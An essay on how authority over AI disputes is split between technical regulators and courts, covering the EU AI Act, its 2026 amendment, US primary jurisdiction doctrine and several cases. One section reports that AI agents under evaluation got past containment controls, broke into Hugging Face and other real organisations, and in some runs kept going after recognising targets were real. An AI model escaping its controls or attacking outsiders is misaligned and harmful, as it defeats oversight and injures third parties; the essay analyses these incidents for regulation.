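# Dividing authority between technical AI regulators and courts

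## The bodies involved and the ways a question passes between them

Governments usually divide control over a risky technology between bodies that know the technology and bodies that know the law. A regulator, which American sources call an agency, is a public body whose specialist staff apply and enforce a technical law. A generalist court hears cases of many kinds, and its judges need no technical training. Most disputes about artificial intelligence require both technical and legal knowledge, so whoever divides authority between the two bodies must decide which one answers each question, in what order, and how far the other must accept the answer.

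The European Union provides the clearest example. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU passed a binding general law, the AI Act of 2024, when governments elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The AI Office, which is part of the EU's executive, the European Commission, regulates the most capable models.

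Suppose the AI Office tests a new model and concludes that a criminal with little skill could use it to break into hospital networks. This is a technical finding, meaning a regulator's conclusion about what a system does, can do or is likely to do. The Commission tells the developer to withdraw the model, and the developer sues. Its lawyers argue that the testers switched off safeguards that real users would face, that the model was still a research project, which the Act exempts, and that nobody showed the developer the test results. They also ask for interim relief, a temporary order that holds until the court decides the case, so that the model can stay on sale.

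Any judge can deal with the complaint about the undisclosed results. The complaint about the safeguards is harder, because it depends on how attackers behave and what the tests measured. The standard of review determines how closely the court re-examines the regulator's decision. The judge may also show deference, which means giving the AI Office's answer more weight than its reasons alone would justify, because of who gave it. In a merits appeal, the reviewing body instead decides afresh whether the decision was right. Some countries give such appeals to a specialist tribunal, a court or independent appeal body that covers one field and often has technically trained members. In Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal, for instance, economists and accountants sit beside a lawyer. The AI Act sets up no such tribunal, so the developer would go to the EU's General Court, which is a generalist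 court even though much of its work is technical.

No court has yet decided a case like this one. The nearest event came in June 2026, when the US federal government ordered the developer Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The order drew wide criticism, according to Digital Journal's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026). *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that within two weeks a customer, an American legal-technology firm with Canadian developers, had sued the government. So the party that sues may know far less about the model than the developer or the government does.

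### Four routes between the bodies

The most familiar route is review, in which a court examines a decision the regulator has made. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's privacy regulator had imposed on OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The same court had granted interim relief a year earlier by suspending the fine.

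The Rome case also shows how little of a technical dispute a court may decide. The regulator had alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and no system for checking users' ages. OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* explains that the court ruled on one and treated it as disposing of the rest. That ground was procedural, and the judge sat in a section of the court for personal rights and immigration, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*. Three years after the events, no court had ruled on whether the training was lawful.

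A court can also send a question to a regulator. In a full referral, the court pauses its case, through an order called a stay, so that the regulator can answer one question in it. Under the American doctrine of primary jurisdiction, courts pause or dismiss a case so that a regulator can decide an issue first. EU law now contains a more limited version for AI. When the AI Office asks a national judge to authorise an inspection of a company's premises, the judge may ask the Office to explain its suspicions. Under the EUR-Lex text of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the judge checks only whether the coercive measures are arbitrary or excessive, and may not question the need for the inspection or demand the AI Office's file. Because the Office is also the body seeking the authorisation, the judge gets information from an interested party and no neutral expert opinion.

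Courts also put questions to each other. In the EU, a national court can send a preliminary reference, which is a question to the EU's courts about the meaning or validity of EU law, and must then apply the answer. A German administrative court used one to ask whether a credit agency's automated score counts as an automated decision under privacy law. In December 2023, the Court of Justice answered that it does when a lender draws strongly on the score. The higher court in such a case supplies legal authority but has no more technical knowledge than the court that asked.

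Finally, technical knowledge can enter a trial as evidence, without a regulator. In 2024 a judge in Washington State heard expert witnesses and then excluded an AI-enhanced video from a murder trial because forensic video analysts did not accept the method. When technical knowledge enters this way, the parties choose and pay most of the experts, and the judge or jury has to decide which ones to believe.

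A single case can involve several of these routes. In the hospital example, the General Court would review the Commission's decision and hear expert evidence on the tests, and its judgment might then be appealed to the Court of Justice on points of law.

### The European Union at the end of 2026

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, can do many different tasks. A system is the product that people use, such as a chatbot or a tool for ranking job applicants. Different bodies may supervise the two, even when the model runs inside the system.

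Article 88, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, gives the Commission exclusive powers over general-purpose AI models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The AI Office monitors developers and can receive complaints from companies that build on their models (Article 89). The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91) and evaluate a model itself (Article 92). According to the law firm CMS, the Commission's draft rules for evaluations would let it require access to a model through programming interfaces, as well as access to source code, hosting infrastructure and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

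The power in the hospital example sits at the top level, with the European Commission. *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the developer offers there. A request to reduce risk requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, meaning roughly a large-scale risk from the most capable models. Withdrawal is a harsher measure, but the clause on it is subject only to the general condition that the request be necessary and appropriate. A developer would surely argue that the stricter condition applies to withdrawal too.

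The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request. A developer could challenge the request straight away, or refuse it and contest the fine. EU courts normally review only acts with binding legal effect. The threat of a fine suggests that a request has such effect, but no court has ruled on this. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which includes the General Court, has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine and can cancel, reduce or increase it.

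The Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer before it imposes a fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* points to further procedural rights, which the Act borrows from the EU's general law on product safety checks. That law requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and, except in urgent cases, to allow at least ten working days for a response.

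The Commission has recruited 60 outside experts to a scientific panel. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the panel's tasks as warning of systemic risks, advising on how to classify and evaluate models, and supporting national authorities. The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's systemic-risk class. After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, so the panel can prompt an investigation but cannot compel one. The panel does not hear appeals, and these articles do not provide courts with independent technical help.

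Supervising AI systems began as mainly a national task. Under the Act, as published on Springlex, each member state names market surveillance authorities, which can order a company to bring a system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. Several states were slow to name theirs. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cited those delays among its reasons for amending the Act, and proposed that the AI Office supervise many systems. It estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of them filled by redeploying staff.

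Parliament and Council adopted the amendment in July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It left Articles 88 to 94 and 101 as they were and rewrote Article 75, on systems. The division now looks like this:

| What is at issue | Supervisor | Where a challenge goes |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | Commission, through the AI Office | EU's courts |
| A system whose developer, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model | AI Office | EU's courts |
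| A system that is, or sits inside, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office | EU's courts |
| A system that one company builds on another company's model | National authority | National courts |
| A developer's system on its own model, where it concerns regulated products, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, or where police, border authorities or financial institutions provide it | National authority | National courts |

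A business that only uses a system stays under national supervision, unless it belongs to the same group as the provider. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* give coherence and effectiveness as the reasons for transferring supervision, and existing sectoral supervision as the main reason for the exceptions.

The change also affected where companies sue. A company that disputes a national authority's order sues in a national court, and the EU's courts become involved only if a judge there sends them a preliminary reference. A company that disputes an AI Office decision must go to the EU's courts, the only courts that may rule on its legality. But a single product can involve both authorities. If a German firm builds a recruitment tool on an American company's model and the tool discriminates, a German authority examines the tool while the AI Office examines the model, so German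 and EU courts could each review findings about the same behaviour.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems than it has over models. For systems, it can enter and seal business premises, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. Articles 88 to 94, which cover models, contain no similar powers. Since the leading developers make both the model and the chatbot that runs on it, a dispute is likely over whether the AI Office may use evidence from an inspection of the chatbot in a case about the model.

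None of this has been used much so far. The AI Office has held its enforcement powers over models since 2 August 2026. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their models got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and could open formal proceedings that month or in January. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers models that escape during testing, which is the central issue in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Most rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, start only in December 2027 or August 2028, so lawsuits over them are further off.

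### The United States at the end of 2026

The United States has no general AI regulator. Federal agencies act within their own fields. For example, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates self-driving cars, and the Federal Trade Commission acts against deceptive business practices. The June order against Anthropic was an export control. Congress wrote export law to govern who may receive a technology, and a court reviewing such an order has no statutory test for how safe a model must be.

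States fill part of the gap. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and leaves enforcement to its attorney general. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general went further in September 2026, asking a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. In Europe, the AI Office's engineers would consider such a question first, but in Florida a generalist judge does so when deciding on interim relief, with no technical finding from a regulator to review.

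Private lawsuits raise similar questions for judges and juries. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in California, arguing among other things that ChatGPT was defectively designed. A jury that decides such a claim sets something close to a safety standard, though only for the parties in that case.

The federal government may be overseeing frontier models, the most capable AI models, without a statute authorizing it to. A nonprofit has sued the Trump administration for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for these models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. If the group is right, courts will struggle to review that regime until someone can show them its decisions. Congress's failure to pass laws largely leaves the matter to judges for now. The new chief judge of the federal court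 for Northern California has asked whether it will leave them "to figure out how we're going to do this", according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*.

### Four tests for a division of authority

Any arrangement of these bodies can be judged by its accuracy, speed, consistency and resistance to capture.

Accuracy is how often the body that answers a question gets it right. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, writes that administrative law usually starts from the assumption that agencies know more about their field than the courts that oversee them. Courts compensate by checking the process, for example whether the agency gave its true reasons and considered all the evidence. Accuracy is hard to measure. The most readily available figure is how often courts overturn a regulator, but it only measures disagreement, and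 the Rome judgment shows that a court can overturn a decision without addressing the technology.

Speed matters because an answer can come too late to be useful. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI in November 2024 over conduct that dated partly from March 2023, and lost in court sixteen months after the fine. Developers replace their leading models several times in such a period. Some of the new EU rules set deadlines. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system, the Office has four months to say whether it will act, but the courts that review the Office have no comparable deadline.

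Consistency means that similar cases get similar answers across regulators, courts and countries. The Omnibus recitals list "inconsistent interpretations" and "divergent enforcement" as problems to avoid. A single regulator with a single line of appeal makes consistency easier to achieve, but its mistakes apply everywhere.

Capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, or of another organised group, over its legal purpose. Caputo treats it as one way an expert agency drifts from the goals lawmakers set. A single industry has more difficulty gaining influence over judges who hear all kinds of cases, which is a reason to keep them involved even where they know less than the agency.

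The tests often conflict. EU lawmakers barred national judges from reviewing whether an AI Office inspection is necessary. The rule makes inspections faster and more consistent, since no local court can delay one on that ground. But a mistaken or improperly motivated inspection may go ahead, and the company can contest its legality only afterwards, in the EU's courts.

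## Sorting a dispute into questions of law, fact, prediction and policy

The complaint "this model is too dangerous to sell" raises at least four questions, and no single body is best placed to answer them all. How often did the model in the hospital example break into the test network (fact)? How many criminals would use it that way if it stayed on sale (prediction)? How many break-ins are too many (policy)? Does the AI Act let the Commission withdraw a model that dangerous (law)? The AI Office can answer the first question by counting break-ins in its test logs, but it can't use those logs to determine the limits of its powers.

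Whoever sorts a dispute should keep splitting it until a single kind of work would settle each part.

| What would settle it | Kind of question | Who has the better claim | What remains for the other body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the statute | Law | Court | The regulator acts on its own reading until a court rules |
| Finding out what happened | Fact | Regulator | The court checks that the evidence supports the finding and that the company had a chance to answer it |
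| Forecasting what a system will do | Prediction | Regulator | The court checks the method and the stated uncertainty |
| Choosing how much risk to accept | Policy | Legislature, or the regulator if the legislature left the choice to it | The court checks that the choice stays within the statute and respects rights |

The main reason to give questions of law to a court is that a regulator interpreting its own statute is deciding how much power it has. A high court's interpretation also applies to later cases, so other companies can use it to plan.

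A regulator is better placed than a court to find facts because it can demand documents and run its own tests, while a court mostly sees what the parties bring. The case for deferring to its findings is weaker when the regulator is also the accuser, as the Commission is when it fines a developer, and a court then has good reason to examine the evidence closely. Where no regulator has made a finding, as in Florida's case against OpenAI, the court has to establish the facts itself.

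American judges have left forecasts largely to regulators. Hammond (2024), in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, cites *Baltimore Gas*, a 1983 case about radioactive releases in which the Supreme Court said a court must be "at its most deferential" when a regulator works at the frontiers of science. She explains this deference partly by competence, since a court is more likely than the regulator to get the science wrong. That argument applies only in part to AI. The AI Office has barely begun enforcing the Act and has no record of good forecasts, so for now its claim to deference rests on its access to the models.

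Hammond's other reason is that unelected judges should hesitate to overrule bodies that answer to elected politicians. This supports leaving policy choices to the legislature, but the legislature often passes them on to the regulator by using words such as "acceptable" or "adequate". The regulator should then openly acknowledge that it is making a policy choice.

Regulators often ask courts to defer to their "expertise". Hammond finds that lawyers use this word for several things, including familiarity with a statute, experience of making policy and scientific competence. Only scientific competence is a reason to accept a forecast, so a judge should ask which kind of expertise the regulator means.

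### The escaped agents

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task by taking actions on a computer, such as running code or opening websites. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking skills, several of the company's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations.

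*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the Commission asked developers, among other things, whether models run in environments the models cannot break out of. Before it can act on the answers, the Commission needs to know whether the AI Act covers tests in such environments. Interpreting the Act would settle that question, so the EU's courts should have the final say on it.

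Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, as quoted by the AI safety lab Apollo Research, exempts research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both remarks.

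The official's position has little support in Article 2(8), which depends on when a model reaches the market and contains no exception for escapes. According to Euronews, the Commission compares an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. The comparison is a good reason for lawmakers to cover escapes, but a court would still have to decide whether the existing text can be read to cover them.

The Commission also argues that developers must assess and reduce risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run, as it told Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Stanciuc reports that the Commission's investigators may therefore treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But this argument can blur two questions that *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) separates. One is what a developer owes during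 development for a model that the Act covers. The other is whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company.

Whether the duties apply depends largely on how the company used the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends them to models that a company uses only internally, if the internal work is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The Commission's guidelines state its interpretation, but it describes them as not legally binding. Pistillo argues that internal use generally brings a model under the Act unless scientific research is its sole purpose, but that the Act probably doesn't cover testing before any such use.

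The legal question depends on facts that differ by model. OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face attack to a research model that it never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Anthropic's incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. If any of these models was already on the EU market when its test ran, the words "prior to" do not clearly exempt that test. The AI Office should establish each model's release date and internal uses before anybody asks a court about the exemption, because otherwise the court may rule on a situation that never occurred.

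The Commission is already acting on its own reading of the Act. Soares reports that it has acknowledged that a report the Act required from OpenAI, about an earlier escape in May, is missing. Commentators disagree about what the reporting duty covers. The Next Web, in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, doubts that it covers the unreleased research model. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

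What the agents did is a question of fact, and so far most of the evidence has come from the companies. OpenAI commissioned an outside analysis from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the analysis ran to 91 pages but that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Some of the events that matter most for judging OpenAI's conduct happened earlier. The Next Web, drawing on OpenAI's own report, writes that a team saw models reaching the internet in late May and that staff let the test continue after an alert on 27 June. Anthropic has promised METR wider access, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. A regulator can set the scope of an inquiry itself, which is a strong reason to give it this part of the dispute. Constantin reports that the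 AI Office had already found that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient.

Some statements that look factual are forecasts. Anthropic judges its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, and somebody had left it connected to the internet while the instructions told Claude it was offline. If Anthropic is right, better configuration should prevent most repeats. But in all four runs that hit one of the organisations, Claude eventually recognised the system was real and never stopped for that reason.

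The question of whether agents will escape again therefore belongs with people who can test them. The evidence conflicts. Anthropic's newest model stopped once it identified its target as real, while the two older ones carried on. The company finds this cautiously encouraging but warns that three incidents are not a controlled experiment. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, the Commission's scientific panel told it that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. Google disclosed a similar incident in September. OpenAI found one possible warning sign: 93% of the tasks that its agents discussed on an improvised message board came from 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Unlike a judge, the AI Office could investigate further by giving older and newer models the same impossible task in a sealed network with realistic targets.

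Even a perfect forecast would not settle how much containment is enough. If a developer runs 3,000 tests without an escape, it can be 95% confident that the true escape rate is below about one in 1,000, provided that future tests resemble past ones. At that rate, a set of runs as large as the one Anthropic reviewed would produce about 141 escapes. More testing cannot show whether 141 is too many. Stricter isolation would reduce the number but make tests less realistic, so developers might learn less about what their models can do.

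The EU's code of practice for these models, as Pistillo quotes it, allows development to proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". Lawmakers have not set a numerical limit for acceptable risk, so the Commission has to choose one or approve a developer's choice. A court should ask only whether that choice is lawful, reasoned and proportionate. If the courts decide that the exemption covers the tests, the choice returns to lawmakers.

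### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Legislators can also do some of the sorting in advance. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Identifying these models would normally require a difficult forecast. Article 51 uses a count instead, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The count is mostly a question of fact. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The developer has the records and must notify the Commission within two weeks.

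But the two sides can agree on every number in those records and still disagree about the total. The Act's recitals include in the total the computation used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune a model, which means training it further to improve it. Whether those words cover a particular activity is a question of law.

Under Article 52, a developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This again requires a forecast, but only for the few models above the threshold, and the developer, which knows most about its model, has to make the case. The AI Office should assess the developer's evidence, while a court should decide what counts as a relevant argument. For example, Article 51 is about capabilities while Article 52 is about risks, so a developer might claim that a very capable model is safe because of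 its safeguards. The AI Office's engineers have no special insight into whether the Act allows that claim.

The 10²⁵ threshold was a policy choice. A count of training computation is quick to check but only a crude proxy for danger, and it gets cruder as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. The Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold, subject to objection by Parliament or Council, and designate models below it. A developer that thinks the threshold is wrong should normally complain to those institutions. If it thinks its own model is harmless, it should take its evidence to the AI Office.

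### How sorting goes wrong

Regulators have a reason to pass off policy choices as scientific findings. In 1995 the American legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a "science charade" in the regulation of toxic chemicals, in which agencies presented their choices about safe exposure as though science had dictated them. An AI regulator could easily do the same by announcing that a model "failed the cybersecurity evaluation" because 12 of 100 attacks succeeded and the limit was 10. The announcement would make the failure sound like purely a test result, even though somebody had to choose the limit.

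Aaron Nielson, another legal scholar, argues that American courts now reward agencies for presenting policy choices as science. Since the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but they still often defer on science. Agencies therefore have "strong and virtually inescapable incentives to conceal policy choices", a phrase quoted in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Professor Aaron Nielson on the Dangers of a Post-Chevron “Science Charade”* (2026). The foundation campaigns for smaller government, and its commentator was lead counsel for the fishing companies in *Loper Bright*, so neither is neutral.

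The argument is about incentives and does not measure how often agencies give in to them. Nielson accepts that agencies probably don't always do so, and that courts can catch bad cases by checking whether an agency's reasons are coherent. He also worries about the opposite mistake, suspicious judges rejecting sound science. He proposes clearer instructions from Congress and more formal procedures.

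The incentive should exist wherever courts examine policy more closely than science, including in Europe. A simple precaution is to require the regulator to publish the test result, the forecast with its uncertainty, and the limit separately, with reasons for each. The company can then challenge one of them without having to challenge the others.

Courts make a different mistake when they settle a technical point while appearing only to interpret a statute. Hammond's example is *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that wetlands count as "waters of the United States" only if they have a continuous surface connection to a larger body of water. Hammond objects that this ignores hydrology, because water also moves underground. The Court's defenders can answer that Congress may draw a legal line that doesn't follow hydrology.

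Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on whether the ruling would still hold if its technical premise were false. A ruling that "waters" ordinarily means things like lakes and rivers would hold even if wetlands affected lakes through groundwater. But if the court reasons that wetlands without a surface connection do not affect lakes, it has made a scientific claim and needs evidence.

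A judge might make the same mistake with the AI Act's testing exemption by reading it broadly on the assumption that a model in testing cannot harm outsiders. The summer's incidents show that this assumption is false. The broad reading may still be right, but it would need some other support.

### Questions that will not split

A serious objection to this sorting is that hard cases are hard because law, fact and policy are tangled together in them. Desai points out in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence* that *Loper Bright* insists that courts decide questions of law but leaves open who decides "mixed questions of law and fact", which require applying a legal standard to particular events. Many of these call for an agency's expertise.

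In July 2026, European lawmakers added a ban to the AI Act that raises all four kinds of question. As *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, the ban prohibits selling systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. It covers systems designed for that purpose, as well as any system for which such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and which lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A laboratory can check whether the outcome is reproducible. But whether a safeguard is reasonable and adequate depends on what the words require (law), what other developers have achieved (fact), how users will try to get round it (prediction), and how much misuse society will tolerate (policy).

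In *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the standard of review for a mixed question of law and fact depends on whether answering it involves mainly legal or mainly factual work. The case was about the division of labour between trial and appeal judges, but the same test can be applied between courts and regulators.

The first step in sorting a dispute is to identify what the parties disagree about. If they would still disagree after accepting the same facts and forecasts, the remaining dispute is about law or policy. A court should decide it if the answer would be a general rule that would also apply to other companies, and the body that the legislature authorised should decide it if the answer is a level of acceptable risk. If agreement on the facts or forecasts would end the dispute, the regulator should decide.

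Sometimes even this fails, and the regulator should then answer the whole question first, giving separate reasons for each element. The court decides the legal element for itself and reviews the others with more restraint. If it cannot tell which element produced the result, it should send the decision back for clearer reasons. The regulator goes first because a court can later correct the regulator's legal errors, whereas a court that goes first has no technical findings to work from. Sending a decision back causes delay, and the company may have to comply in the meantime. If the parties disagree about how to sort the question, the court should have the last word, because they are disagreeing about which questions the statute gave to the regulator and which to the court.

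Suppose a company's filter blocks 95% of attempts to make the banned images, and a regulator calls it inadequate. Both accept the 95% figure, but the company says the Act requires only a serious effort, while the regulator says it requires the best available protection. That is a general question about the meaning of "adequate", so a court should answer it. The recitals support the regulator's reading, since they link adequacy to "state-of-the-art measures". If the company then claims no rival blocks more than 95%, the regulator can test the rivals' filters.

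## Sending a technical question from a court to a regulator

Many disputes reach a judge before any regulator has examined them. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues the developer for damages. The case may depend on whether someone with little skill could have got past the model's safeguards. The judge can let the parties' experts argue about that, or pause the case so that a regulator can find out.

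For more than a century, American courts have paused cases to send technical questions to regulators, under the doctrine of primary jurisdiction. The main risk is delay, which a judge can limit by setting terms at the start.

### From railway rates to a general doctrine

The doctrine of primary jurisdiction began with a lawsuit in which a Texas cotton company argued in state court that a railway's freight rate was unreasonably high. Santaguida (2007) explains in *The Primary Jurisdiction Two-Step* that Congress had required reasonable rates and told the Interstate Commerce Commission to judge them, but had also let injured customers sue in court. In *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Abilene Cotton Oil* (1907), the US Supreme Court nevertheless held that the Commission had to rule on the rate first. Otherwise, courts might disagree about whether the same rate was reasonable, and Congress's uniform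 system would break down.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Western Pacific Railroad Company* (1956) set out the modern test. The army had shipped 211 loads of steel bomb cases filled with napalm gel, without the parts that would ignite them. The railways charged the high rate for "incendiary bombs", while the government wanted the lower rate for gasoline in steel drums. A court can interpret ordinary words itself, but under an earlier decision, a regulator goes first when a word has a technical sense and the court would need outside evidence to apply it. The Court held that the Interstate Commerce Commission should decide both what the rate covered and whether it was reasonable.

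AI statutes contain many technical terms. For example, the EU's ban on systems that make intimate images without consent depends partly on whether an outcome is "reproducible", a term a judge can hardly apply without knowing how engineers test for it.

The Court said that "no fixed formula exists" for deciding when to refer. A judge should ask whether the case calls for the uniform answers and expert knowledge that justify the doctrine.

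Lower courts later extended the doctrine. In *In re Demaree Reed*, a Texas Supreme Court case of June 2026, Justice Evan Young describes two versions. In the original version, the legislature has given an issue to the regulator alone, so the court must wait for the regulator's answer. In the newer version, the court has the power to decide the issue itself but wants the regulator's advice. Young notes that the US Supreme Court has hinted at the newer version but never squarely endorsed it. A damages claim against an AI developer would usually fall under the newer version, because few statutes give an AI question exclusively to a regulator.

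### How a referral works

The judge begins with a question of law: does a statute give the regulator authority over the issue? If it does, the judge has a choice to make. Federal courts commonly consider four factors, which Pratt (1995), in *National Communications Association, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, lists for the federal appeals court in New York:

- whether the question is within judges' ordinary experience or needs the regulator's technical or policy knowledge
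- whether it falls particularly within the regulator's discretion
- whether there is a substantial danger of inconsistent rulings
- whether anyone has already applied to the regulator

The judge must also weigh the benefits against the likely delay. The federal appeals court for the western states uses a shorter test, under which a judge may refer an issue that is new or "particularly complicated" and that Congress has assigned to a regulator. A trial court quoted this test in *Medal v. Amazon* (2026), a case about dietary supplements.

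A judge who refers a question to a regulator usually stays the case, but may dismiss it if that would not unfairly disadvantage the parties. A stay is safer for the claimant, who has to sue again after a dismissal and may miss the deadline for doing so. The court also keeps its authority over a stayed case, so it can grant interim relief if the product is causing harm.

When a court refers a question to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, it tells the parties to start a proceeding there. One of them must then file a complaint or ask for a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of what the law requires. The word "referral" is misleading because, as the FCC explains, the court "refers nothing" to it. In many of these cases, the FCC encourages parties to call its staff before filing. Some statutes let a court ask a regulator directly, but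 Santaguida reports that judges more often leave this to the parties. The party that benefits from delay may then have to start the proceeding.

After the regulator answers, the parties return to the trial court. Trial courts have traditionally reviewed a regulator's factual conclusions with some restraint. The FCC's orders had a stronger effect, because Congress had given federal appeals courts the exclusive power to decide whether they were valid. In guidance from before 2025, the FCC told litigants that the trial court must accept its decision as "a binding statement of law".

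### What *McLaughlin* changed

The Supreme Court rejected that view in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* on 20 June 2025, by six votes to three. McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, had sued in 2014 over unsolicited advertising faxes. While the suit was pending, the FCC declared that the law on junk faxes didn't cover faxes received through online services. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?*, the lower courts treated the declaration as binding, the trial court ended the class action, and McLaughlin was left with a claim for $6,000.

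The Supreme Court held that trial courts must interpret the statute for themselves. They owe the regulator's reading "appropriate respect" but need not follow it, according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. A trial court that disagrees with the regulator decides only who is liable in its own case and does not declare the regulator's order invalid, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v McKesson Corp* (2025).

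Justice Kagan, dissenting, predicted that courts would now disagree about what regulators' rulings mean and whether they are valid. The majority replied that such disagreements are common and that the Supreme Court can resolve them. That may be true, but resolving them can take years, and the doctrine was originally meant to avoid them.

The ruling already matters for AI. In February 2024 the FCC declared that the legal restrictions on robocalls with an "artificial" voice cover AI-generated voices. A company sued over AI calls can now ask the trial judge to interpret "artificial" differently.

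*McLaughlin* weakens referrals of legal questions much more than referrals of factual ones. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a party may also attack a regulator's order as arbitrary, but the court then asks whether the regulator's work was reasonable and doesn't repeat it. For example, a regulator might test a model's safeguards and report that 12 of 100 unskilled attackers got through, which is evidence that would be hard to produce in a courtroom. If it also reports that the safeguards are legally "adequate", the judge has to decide that point again.

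It is not entirely clear who may reopen a regulator's answer. The Court's holding concerned "different parties" from those who had challenged the order in an appeals court, so a company that appealed and lost is probably bound. It is less clear whether a company is bound if it took part in a referral, lost and didn't appeal. If such a company may try again before the trial judge, it has a reason to skip the appeal.

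### How long courts have waited

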